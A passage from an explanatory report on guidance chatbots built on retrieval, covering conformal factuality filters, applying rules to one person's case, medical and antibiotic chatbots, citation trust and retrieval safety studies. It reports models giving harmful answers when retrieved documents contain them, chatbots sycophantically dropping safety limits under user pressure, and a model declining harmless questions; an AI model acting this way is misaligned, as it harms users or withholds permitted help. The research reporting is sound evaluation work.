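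Retrieved passages allow a different score. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, use embeddings to score a claim c in answer to a question q:

score(c) = the highest value of sim(q, d) · sim(c, d) over the retrieved passages d

A claim scores well if some passage resembles both the question and the claim. In a test with GPT-4o on biographies, with a target of 85%, a filter using this score removed only 8.9% of the claims, while one using the model's own confidence removed 86.8%. Part of that difference probably arose because the passages had already made the answers more accurate.

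Results from 2026 are less encouraging. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers from a system that decides when to search again. They took 60 questions from each of three collections and repeatedly split each set into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The table shows GPT-6 Luna's results on questions people had typed into a search engine.

| Target | Answers with anything left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
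|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| 80% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 78.1% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% |
| 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |

At the 90% target, almost half of the questions got no answer, and only 84.5% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. This is consistent with the theorem, which counts an empty answer as correct. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports a more extreme result. With GPT-4o-mini and a 95% target, 96.4% of the answers met the standard, but only 9.7% had any content, and 71.7% of those were fully supported.

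The small calibration sets explain some of the loss at 95%. With 30 questions, k is ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the threshold is the highest V in the set, and one high-scoring error sets it for every user. This raises the real target to 30/31, or about 97%. An operator with several hundred questions would probably keep more. At the 90% target, the real figure is 28/31, or 90.3%, so rounding can't explain the losses there.

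### Guarantees of other kinds

*TRAQ* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2023) guarantees that a set of answers contains a correct one. It applies the method once to the passages and once to the answers, and the two error rates add up, so 5% for each gives 10% overall. With GPT-3.5 and a 90% target, the sets averaged 5.9 to 12.6 different answers, depending on the collection. When asked who starred with Judy Garland in *A Star Is Born*, the system returned five names, including the correct answer, James Mason, but also Garland. The guarantee doesn't identify which answer in the set is correct, so a tenant who is told that the repair grant pays £400, £500 or £550 still doesn't know the amount.

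Li and colleagues also tested only questions for which the search had found the right passage and the model could produce a correct answer within 30 attempts. Their results therefore don't cover questions for which the search finds nothing relevant.

In *C-RAG*, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) leave the answers whole and calculate an upper limit on their average risk. They tested this with Llama-2-7b on four text-writing tasks, defining risk as 1 minus ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference text, which makes it a poor measure of truth. For example, if the reference is "Tenants need the landlord's consent", the answer "Tenants never need the landlord's consent" reverses the rule but keeps all five words and adds only one. The usual formula gives a ROUGE-L of 2 × 5 / (6 + 5) ≈ 0.91, so the risk is only 0.09.

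Some newer methods limit the share of errors among the claims instead of requiring an error-free answer. *CiteGuard* describes one that keeps some sentences, with citations, and withholds the rest. Under a 10% error limit, a system could keep ten claims in every answer and get one wrong every time, and the wrong one could be the income limit.

The method can also select evidence. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) uses it to keep passages that probably come from the correct source. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) uses it to select one set of passages that support a claim and another that contradict it. That could help when two guidelines disagree, but the guarantee covers only whether the sets include the relevant evidence. The accuracy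 of the system's verdict depends on the quality of its scores.

### An average over questions

A 90% guarantee doesn't mean that each person has a 90% chance of an error-free answer. Suppose that nine in ten questions are simple and the rest involve a second income in the household. If the filtered answers are error-free for 96% of the simple questions and 36% of the others, the average is

0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.90

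The system meets its target but fails most people who have a working partner. Ye, Pan and Li warn in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that a single threshold can give hard questions too little protection and easy ones more than they need. They also explain that, without strong assumptions, no method can use a finite calibration set to give an exact guarantee for every individual question.

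Feng and colleagues partly address this by calibrating a separate threshold for each topic. On a medical collection with five parts, their filter came close to the target in every part. This takes more work, since ten topics with 99 questions each would need 990 labelled answers. The system must also be able to identify which group a question belongs to. A chatbot can identify a question about housing, but it can't put the tenant in a "two incomes" group if the message doesn't mention a partner.

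The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. With 99 calibration questions and a 90% target, about one operator in twenty would get a threshold whose true success rate is roughly 85% or lower. Li and colleagues tested a stricter version that limits this risk, but on biomedical questions it increased the average answer set from 8.9 to 16.3 answers.

### Labels and changing guidance

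The theorem assumes that the calibration labels are correct. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as correct, so answers containing them can still satisfy the guarantee. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the claims, and Rehman and Yeh used the same model to write and judge each answer. If the judge accepts "your income" where the leaflet has "total household income", the filter will let the error through and the answer will count as correct under the guarantee. People who know the guidance should therefore label the calibration set, or at least check a large sample of the labels.

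A guarantee can also stop holding without any change to the software. Suppose the operator calibrates the system on the £500 leaflet, and a new edition then raises the grant to £600. If the old leaflet stays in the index, the claim "The grant pays £500" still closely matches a passage and scores well. The calibration set contained no high-scoring errors of this kind, so the threshold may be too low to delete the outdated claim.

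Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. They calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a different model. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. They also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the share, but many more answers were left empty. In a similar test on a fact-checking collection, Jenkins and Cardei found that their evidence sets missed the target by up to 12.7 percentage points.

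Kang and colleagues extend their proof to questions that differ from the calibration set by a limited amount. But the operator has to specify that limit in advance, and a larger limit gives a weaker guarantee. Few benefits offices could estimate how much the public's questions will change after a budget. Whenever the guidance, the model or the mix of questions changes, it is more practical to recalculate the threshold using a newly labelled sample of real questions, since questions generated from the documents are a poor substitute.

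### When the filter deletes the exception

Under the theorem's definition, deleting a claim can never make an answer wrong. With advice it can. Suppose the tenant who earns £24,000 asks about the repair grant, the threshold is 0.45, and the model's answer makes four claims with these invented scores:

| Claim | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The grant pays £500. | 0.62 | Kept |
| Tenants need the landlord's consent. | 0.55 | Kept |
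| It pays nothing if total household income exceeds £30,000. | 0.41 | Deleted |
| The money arrives within six weeks. | 0.38 | Deleted |

The filter correctly removes the invented six weeks, but it also removes the income limit. Both remaining claims are true and the leaflet supports them, so the answer counts as a success, although it now misleads any household over the limit. Groundedness rises from 3/4 to 1, while completeness falls from 1 to 2/3.

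Exceptions may be especially likely to score low. The tenant's message doesn't mention the household, so a passage about household income may not resemble it closely. If the score counts how often newly generated answers repeat a claim, a condition that the model mentions only sometimes will also score below the headline amount. Chen and colleagues measure whether a filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question, but they don't examine exceptions separately.

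Feng and colleagues give an example close to this problem, in which someone asked how soon they could take Tylenol after a cocktail. At a 75% target, the filter deleted the true claim that there is no exact waiting time, because its score of 0.231 was below the threshold of 0.257. The filter kept a claim that a small amount of alcohol with the drug is usually safe. The deleted claim addressed the person's question about timing, though Feng and colleagues regard it as irrelevant. Without it, the person gets the reassurance but no warning that the sources give no exact time.

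An operator can reduce the risk by treating a rule and its condition as a single claim, both in calibration and in use. The filter then keeps or deletes "The grant pays £500 if total household income is no more than £30,000" as a whole. A stricter option is to withhold the entire answer if any claim falls below the threshold, and send the reader to the official page. The theorem still holds, because an empty answer counts as correct, and nobody receives an answer with its exception removed, but more people get no answer. Neither change helps if the original answer omitted the income limit, because the filter can only delete claims.

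## Applying general guidance to one person's case

Guidance covers many situations, but each reader is in only one, so an answer can match the text exactly and still be wrong for the person who asked. This happens when the person leaves out a fact the rule depends on, as in LITRG's question about the winter heating payment, where other income could reverse the answer. It also happens when an exception applies to the person, or when the answer has to combine two rules. A completeness score won't reveal the error if the answer states every rule but misapplies one.

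### Four steps for a household on £32,000

A careful adviser would take roughly these steps:

1. Identify the conditions in the guidance that could affect this person.
2. Ask for any missing fact that could change the answer.
3. Apply the rules in order, starting with those that can settle the case.
4. State what the answer assumes.

Suppose a tenant writes, "I rent my flat and our household income is £32,000. Can I get the repair grant?" Under the current leaflet, a tenant qualifies only if total household income is no more than £30,000 and the landlord consents. The tenant has given the income but hasn't mentioned consent.

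An income of £32,000 is £2,000 over the limit, and the grant pays nothing above the limit, so the household gets none of the £500. The system therefore doesn't need to check consent. A system that checked consent before income might tell the tenant to get a letter from the landlord that could make no difference.

The answer still rests on assumptions. The tenant wrote "our household income", which probably means everyone's income, but the leaflet doesn't define income or say whether the limit applies before or after tax. A good reply might be: "No, the grant pays nothing if total household income is over £30,000. This assumes your £32,000 is the total for everyone in your home, counted the way the council counts it. If you're unsure, it's worth checking with the council before ruling the grant out."

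For the earlier tenant, who earns £24,000 and hasn't mentioned a partner, the second step takes the most work, and the wording of the question matters. Someone thinking of their own wages may answer yes to "Is your income under £30,000?", so it is better to ask "What is the total income of everyone in your household?", which gets the figure the rule uses.

Asking questions lengthens the conversation and collects personal information. A household total is enough here, and a partner's name or employer is unnecessary. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) includes a useful model, a prompt for an assistant on American food benefits. It instructs the assistant to ask concise questions about the person's circumstances and to avoid personal details that the policy question doesn't require.

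### Whether models ask

In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models ask for the facts they need. They used plain-English eligibility rules for 82 New York City benefits and had one language model play members of the public, each with an invented household of up to six people. The model being tested received the rules, asked one question at a time and decided when it had enough information to judge whether the household qualified. A household qualified if any member did.

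GPT-4o performed about as well as random guessing. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines the share of "eligible" verdicts that were right with the share of eligible cases that the model found. Random guessing scored 36.3 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 38.1 when it answered directly and 35.7 when it first wrote out its reasoning.

Models often signaled that they were ready before they had the facts. Although the prompt included an instruction to consider every member of the household, their questions were usually only about the person in the conversation and rarely about who lived there. These omissions would lead to poor advice for a tenant with a working partner.

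Toles and colleagues improved matters by having a model turn each benefit's rules into a short program before the conversation. For the repair grant, the program might be:

1. If total household income is more than £30,000, return £0.
2. If the person rents and the landlord has not consented, return £0.
3. Otherwise, return £500.

The program starts with no facts. When it reaches a line that needs one, it stops, and the language model asks the person for it and stores the reply. The program then runs again from the top, and this repeats until it can return a result. For the £32,000 household, the program would finish at the first line, so the model would never ask about the landlord.

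This raised GPT-4o's score to 55.6 with about the same number of questions, but the system was still far from reliable. On a set of realistic households, its verdicts were right 86.8% of the time, but always answering "not eligible" would have been right 84.5% of the time, because only 15.5% of the cases were eligible. The program also could not continue when someone replied "I don't know", and a mistake in the code would recur for every user, but staff can read and test a program before anyone relies on it.

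*PeerCoPilot* (2025), an assistant for mental-health support workers, divides the work similarly. GPT-4 extracts a person's age, monthly income and savings, and fixed formulas then assess which benefits the person is likely to qualify for. This makes the arithmetic dependable, but the result will still be wrong if the model records one person's income as the household's.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones apply short sets of rules much better. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that every leading model tested on the English-language requirement for British citizenship scored 100%, while the much smaller GPT-5-nano scored 48.8%. The test isolates reasoning about the rules, so it gives little evidence of whether the models would notice a missing fact and ask for it. Neither this test nor the New York one involved searching for the rules.

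### Manuals of thousands of pages

Official manuals are usually longer than the leaflet. In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 two professional tasks that require applying a long manual to a single case.

In diagnosis coding, the model reads a summary of a hospital stay and lists every applicable code from ICD-10-CM, the American classification of diagnoses. It must find candidate codes in a 1,304-page index, choose the exact version from a 1,942-page list, and check 120 pages of guidelines that can exclude a code or require another. The 1,000 test cases averaged about 13 codes each. In federal sentencing, the model works out the offence level, a number that helps set the recommended prison term. The 200 cases had levels from 2 to 43.

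The researchers compared four methods. The first searched the manual once and answered. The second could search repeatedly. The third browsed the manual with tools that opened one entry or section at a time. The fourth split the job among a series of workers that used the same tools and passed notes to one another.

| Method | All codes exactly right | Share of codes found | Offence level exactly right | Average error in levels |
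|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 1% | 33% | 7.5% | 2.87 |
| Repeated searches | 1% | 37% | 11% | 2.80 |
| Browsing with tools | 1% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 3.04 |
| Series of workers | 0.7% | 27.4% | 14.5% | 2.34 |

The last method's sentencing result may understate its accuracy, because in 35 of the 200 cases the provider's content filter blocked the statute's text and the system returned nothing. If the result counts those cases as failures, the method was exactly right in 29 of the other 165, or about 18%.

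### Why early slips compound

One of the sentencing cases shows how the steps depend on one another. The defendant had three offences: a bank-fraud conspiracy, a marijuana conspiracy and aggravated identity theft. The rules exclude the identity theft from this calculation. For the fraud, the offence level starts at 7 and rises by 16 for the size of the loss, 2 for the number of victims, 2 for sophisticated methods and 3 for the defendant's role, making 30. The marijuana offence starts at 24 and rises by 2 for the premises and 3 for the role, making 29. The rules for combining offences take the higher level and add 2, which gives 32. Accepting responsibility then lowers the level by 3, to a final 29.

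Suppose the system misses the increase for the number of victims. The level for the fraud offence then drops to 28, below the marijuana offence's 29. The system adds 2 to 29, subtracts 3 and reports 28. These later steps all follow the manual, so checking them would not reveal the mistake.

Soni and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts by the tool-browsing method and recorded the first visible error in each. In 38, the system made choices that were inconsistent with the case as a whole, often by choosing a wrong starting term or section and then continuing sensibly from there. Seven others stopped before finishing the job, and five missed a required element such as a mandatory reduction.

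Long lists of codes are also hard to get entirely right because small error rates compound, as they do across the five conditions for a good answer. If errors are independent, a system that gets each code right 95% of the time would get all 13 right about 51% of the time. At 70% per code, the figure is about 1%.

### How severe the test is

Exact match gives no credit for getting 12 of 13 codes right, and it treats an offence level that is one too low the same as one that is ten too low. Human coders also disagree, so even an expert might not score close to 100%. In sentencing, the reference answer is the offence level proposed in one side's memorandum, usually the government's. Reviewers checked that level against the case documents.

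The instructions probably lowered the coding scores as well. The prompts for the two search methods instructed GPT-5 to leave out any code whose support was unclear, while the test penalised every omission. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) uses nearly the opposite instruction. Its agent starts with candidate codes from a specialised model, checks each in the manual and submits it unless the patient's notes clearly contradict it. This approach should find more codes, at the risk of including wrong ones.

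Even with these caveats, GPT-5 performed poorly. It found at most 37% of the codes, and its offence levels were wrong by two or three on average. Soni and colleagues point out that a difference of three levels can add tens of months to the recommended sentence. Exact-match scoring can also be too generous. In the fraud case, the marijuana offence alone has an offence level of 29, so a system that ignored the fraud and the final reduction would have matched the correct answer by accident.

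Soni and colleagues tested only GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. Those models would probably score higher, but how much higher is unknown.

Some evidence comes from a newer model on an easier task. In *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.6 on 180 questions about documents at a Japanese university hospital. It answered 81.3% correctly when given ten passages from a single search, and 97.2% when it could browse the documents and run code. Almost all the gain came from questions that required filtering or counting across many documents, where the score rose from 16.7% to 87.8%.

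Browsing seems well worth having for such questions. But the developers wrote the questions themselves and had divided the documents so that each piece answered one question in a single reading. The questions were also about what the documents contained, and didn't require the model to apply dozens of rules to one patient.

### AMIE and the physicians

More favourable results come from medicine. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's research system AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in Canada and India. Patient actors played each of 100 scenarios twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, over three text-chat visits each time. Many scenarios included inconsistent information or several diseases. Both sides could consult 627 guidelines, and specialists rated the care plans without knowing which side had written them.

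AMIE separates gathering facts from applying the guidance. One model talks to the patient and keeps a running summary. Another retrieves whole guidelines, about six on average, then drafts four plans and merges them. Because the second model works from complete documents, its prompt includes exceptions that appear several pages away from the rule, provided the search found the right guideline.

After the first visit, the specialists rated 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, compared with 74% of the physicians' plans. That difference was no longer significant at the later visits. AMIE kept its lead on following the guidelines:

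| Specialists' rating of the treatments | Visit | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the guidelines | 1 | 89% | 75% |
| | 2 | 91% | 76% |
| | 3 | 93% | 81% |
| Sufficiently precise | 1 | 94% | 67% |
| | 2 | 90% | 70% |
| | 3 | 91% | 70% |

This is good evidence that a system can ask questions and fit guidance to a case at least as well as physicians working under the same conditions. Those conditions may have favoured AMIE, since the physicians had to look things up by hand and type their side of the consultation. The scenario writers also based each case on two guidelines in the collection, so there was always relevant guidance to find. The specialists rated plans for actors, so the study didn't measure whether real patients got better.

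A separate test of 600 questions about medicines is weaker evidence that documents help. Google's researchers kept only questions that its Gemini model needed the drug information to answer correctly. AMIE is built on Gemini, so giving it that information was almost certain to improve its score.

### An antibiotic chatbot

In *An antibiotic chatbot*, Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues (2026) tested a retrieval system that answers from the antibiotic guidelines of Oxford University Hospitals. The system attempted 186 of 200 simulated questions. A language-model judge marked 162 of the answers (87%) as fully correct, 14 as partly correct and 10 as incorrect. With the 14 unanswered questions included, the fully correct share falls to 81%.

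Infection specialists reviewed a further 66 questions written by people. The guidelines covered 57 of these, and the chatbot answered 46 of the 57 (81%) fully correctly. It recognised only five of the other nine as outside the guidelines. According to EMJ's *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain*, the mistakes included inappropriate drugs and wrong doses.

Without the local guidelines, the same model got 11% of its answers fully correct, and the much stronger GPT-5.4 got 46%. These results show how much local documents can add, but an answer that contradicts Oxford's policy may still be reasonable medicine elsewhere. They don't show how the chatbot compares with a clinician.

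Performance fell in complex cases, such as those of patients with poor kidney function. Like the partner's income in the grant example, kidney function can change the answer even when the general rule is right. *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship* found a similar weakness when it compared a different chatbot with a hospital's antibiotic specialists. Evaluators rated 94% of the specialists' treatment recommendations as optimal and 63% of the chatbot's. They judged tailoring to the patient harmful or inadequate in 10% of evaluations of the chatbot and 1% of evaluations of the specialists. Errors in adjusting doses for kidney problems were among the most common.

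General educational questions are easier. Kelly (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Custom AI Chatbot for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, tested a retrieval chatbot on 44 questions selected by a specialist. The chatbot cited its documents in 32 answers, and specialists judged 30 of those fully appropriate. The study had no patient participants and no comparison group. The chatbot's prompt forbids starting an answer with "Yes" or "Certainly", an instruction that would also suit a benefits chatbot.

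### What people do with the answer

A system that does well on its own may still fail to help the person using it. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. They randomly assigned people to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked. Participants had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance.

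Tested alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the group without them. Participants often left out important details and didn't always adopt the model's correct suggestions. The trial didn't test a chatbot limited to vetted guidance, but better documents would not make up for symptoms that the person never mentions.

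Professionals may find such tools easier to use. Eolas Medical's *AI in Healthcare* describes a hospital simulation in which researchers randomly assigned participants to use antibiotic guidelines as PDF files, in an app, or through the company's retrieval chatbot. Researchers counted an error when a participant got the drug, dose, route or duration wrong, or failed to consider local resistance. iatroX's *Ask Eolas and Antibiotic Prescribing* reports no errors with the chatbot, six with the app and eight with the PDFs, over 45 simulated cases at one site. The trial was small. Clinicians probably did well partly because they knew which patient details to enter.

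### Whether people check the sources

Citations can increase trust even when nobody reads them, although they are supposed to protect readers from wrong answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer. Participants saw either no citations, one or five. For some of them, the citations were links taken at random from other people's questions.

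Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, although relevant citations raised trust more. One citation raised trust about as much as five. The comparison of the three group sizes treats about 3,000 ratings as independent when they came from only 303 people, so the evidence is weaker than the published significance levels imply.

Participants checked the citations on only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation to see the web address, so they presumably read the sources even less often. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Trust was also lower among participants who checked, but this could be because doubtful people check more often.

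This experiment didn't involve retrieval, because ChatGPT wrote each answer before the researchers searched Google for pages to cite. Google's AI summaries, which draw on search results, are closer to a guidance chatbot. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they very rarely clicked the sources in these summaries. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* gives Pew's figure as 1% of cases. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of pages with a summary and 15% of pages without one, though the two kinds of search may have differed in other ways.

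Other figures are higher because they measure different things. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* that one in four British ChatGPT users say they click through to links, which could mean only occasionally. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior by sharply reducing clicks* describes research in which users opened a second source, not necessarily one the summary cited, in 38% of sessions with a summary. Users also scrolled further when the subject was health or money, so people asking about a grant may be more careful than Pew's average searcher.

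An operator can measure this by logging how often people open the links. Until those figures are available, it is safest to assume that most readers won't open the leaflet, and to put the income limit in the answer itself.

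## Whether vetted documents make answers safe

Good documents make false answers less likely, but an accurate answer can still do harm. Suppose one tenant asks the repair-grant chatbot to forge the landlord's letter of consent. Another writes that losing the grant is the last straw and that they can't see a way to go on. The leaflet contains nothing that would lead the chatbot to refuse the first request or help it support the second tenant.

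### Harmful requests

An and colleagues tested whether a clean document collection makes a model refuse more reliably. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a BM25 search ranked highest. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the documents and 9.2% with them.

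Wikipedia contains some harmful material, so the researchers also had two models check the retrieved paragraphs. For 94.7% of the questions, the check found no harmful answer in any of the five paragraphs. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from some of the models.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
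| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

The overall figure for Llama-3-8B combines its last two columns:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

About four fifths of its unsafe answers therefore came with harmless passages, so removing every harmful page would not have prevented most of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed little, and about 1% of its answers were unsafe overall. Gemma-7B also looks steady, but it declined 22.2% of a separate set of harmless questions even though the passages contained the answers, so it was often failing at the task rather than refusing on safety grounds.

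An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave after retrieving harmless passages, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless text for a harmful purpose, such as turning a document on how to counter climate change denial into a misleading speech promoting it. The grant leaflet could be misused in the same way, because its rule on consent shows what a forged letter would have to state. In other cases, the model added harmful material from its own knowledge that it had not produced when answering without documents. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse questions asked without documents but carries over poorly to summarising sources, though they did not test this. Telling the models to use only the documents barely changed the rate of unsafe answers.

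The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The definition of harm included tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law, though An and colleagues acknowledge that answering legal questions from a collection of statutes may be proper. Some of the answers counted as "unsafe" would be ones that a benefits chatbot is meant to give.

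### When the documents contain the answer

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves instead of relying on a search, which let them separate several possible causes. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions, each with an answer somewhere in Wikipedia, under four conditions:

- no documents
- documents that include the answer
- documents on the same topic that do not include it
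- random documents on harmless topics

The table shows how often each model gave the harmful answer.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | Same topic only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

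These figures measure whether the answer matched the reference. Three safety classifiers separately judged whether it was harmful, and their majority verdicts gave lower rates with a similar pattern. All five models had the highest rate of harmful answers when the documents contained the answer. Documents that were only on the same topic raised the rate clearly for Qwen and slightly for Phi, while the other three models stayed near or below their rates without documents. Random text did not raise the rate for any model.

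Both studies show that a model's refusals without documents do not reliably predict how it will behave with documents. The safest models tended to remain the safest, but Qwen fell from third safest of the five to least safe when the documents contained the answer.

The studies disagree about whether harmless text on the same topic makes answers less safe. An and colleagues found that it raised the rate of unsafe answers in most models. The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. *RAG-Safety-Bench* leaves out requests to write harmful content, such as the misleading speech, and questions that call for legal or medical advice. Many of its questions also ask for details from a particular article, which a model may not know without seeing it. The studies also used different models and classifiers.

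The results with random documents make it unlikely that a longer prompt alone weakens refusals. An and colleagues found that adding more passages made unsafe answers more common, but the search had ranked those passages as relevant.

Neither study shows how today's leading models behave. Indira Saravanan and Fraser didn't test any commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. The largest of the five models they did test had only 14 billion parameters.

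### Refusing and abstaining

The low rates with random documents are less reassuring than they look, because models often abstained rather than refused, replying that the documents did not contain the information. For example, Phi-4 without documents refused a question about causing deaths and suggested contacting the authorities about any safety concerns. With random documents, it replied that it had no information on the subject because the documents were about gardening.

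Refusals and abstentions are both harmless, but an abstention protects people only while the documents lack the answer. If the grant chatbot replies that the leaflet contains no model letter of consent, that reply will stop the forger only until the council adds one to the leaflet. A test that counts every non-answer as a refusal will therefore overstate how safe the system is. The researchers used a language model to sort the replies, and it agreed with human annotators 85% of the time.

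An operator also needs to know which harms a safety classifier covers. Averaged over all models and conditions, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers to questions about fraud and scams, while the other two classifiers flagged 14.8% and 16.2%. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, so fraud mostly falls outside them. A benefits office that relied on ShieldGemma alone could miss fraud, the misuse it is most likely to encounter.

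### A person in distress

The tenant who can't see a way to go on hasn't asked for anything harmful. A search on their message would probably return the passage with the income limit, and an answer based on it could be correct about the grant but ignore the emergency. Replying that the leaflet doesn't cover the subject would be no better.

Adding a crisis guideline to the index solves only part of the problem. The chatbot has to recognise an emergency before it can use the guideline, then direct the person to help and respond sensibly if they decline it or argue.

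*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities in 18 chatbots, without retrieval. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios and helped develop 22 safety criteria, and a language model then played a teenager in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges. At set points, the researchers copied a conversation and continued each copy differently. For example, the teenager might accept help in one copy and decline it in another. They ran all the tests with and without a system prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid emotional dependence.

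| Failure | Without the teen-aware prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence, or failing to reduce it | 54% | 15% |
| Helping with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt helped every chatbot, mostly with behaviour that it explicitly discouraged. It did nothing for indirect signs of suicide risk, where the difficulty is noticing that there is a risk at all. (A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of the copies, so these rates are higher than the share of individual conversations that went wrong.)

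When the teenager kept pressing after a chatbot set a limit, the failure rate rose by 11.8 percentage points for diagnosing mental health conditions and 9.7 points for personal medication advice. With the teen-aware prompt, it still rose by 9.9 and 7.7 points. Sycophancy can therefore lead a model to abandon a safety limit as well as a correct answer.

Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning that nine of the chatbots saved before replying. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning did not identify the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but did not plan everything the situation required, and 14% when it identified the risk and planned everything required. This gives some reason to think a retrieved protocol could help by supplying the plan, but *SAFE-Teen* didn't test that, and the system would still have to recognise the emergency to fetch the protocol.

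The teenagers were simulated, and a language model did the scoring. The model matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of the judgments checked, but most of those judgments were about whether a criterion applied. Only 58 cases tested how well it graded the replies themselves.

Chatbots do much better when someone states the danger openly. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, again without retrieval. In each conversation, the user first disclosed suicidal thoughts, and every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. The scripted user then declined that help up to ten times.

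On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending help after 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 after 0.01. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. But repeating the recommendation isn't necessarily good care. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Only 2.0% of all replies that urged the user to seek help asked what was stopping them. Nepal and colleagues say nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

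Newer models can do better in some respects. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored nine somewhat older chatbots for concerning behaviour in 810 simulated conversations. Newer versions generally did better, except for xAI's Grok. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, so a test that stops after the first reply would miss much of it.

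### Chatbots that retrieve mental health material

Few studies in this field isolate what documents contribute. In *When Retrieval Helps* (Oh, Kim and Choi, 2026), a small model answered mental health questions with and without passages from 40 public documents on coping, common conditions and crisis response. Retrieving passages for every question raised the score for specificity from 3.92 to 3.97 but lowered the score for overall quality from 4.15 to 4.12. On questions written to provoke mistakes, retrieval also led to more failures, mostly involving therapy or assumptions about the person.

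The researchers then had the system retrieve only when a question was safety-sensitive or the model's draft seemed to need support. This avoided the extra failures, but the system retrieved for only 9% of the ordinary questions and 7.5% of the provocative ones, so most of its answers were the same ones it gave without documents. The study tested one small model and found small differences, so it is weak evidence that guidance does harm, and it provides no evidence that guidance makes answers safer.

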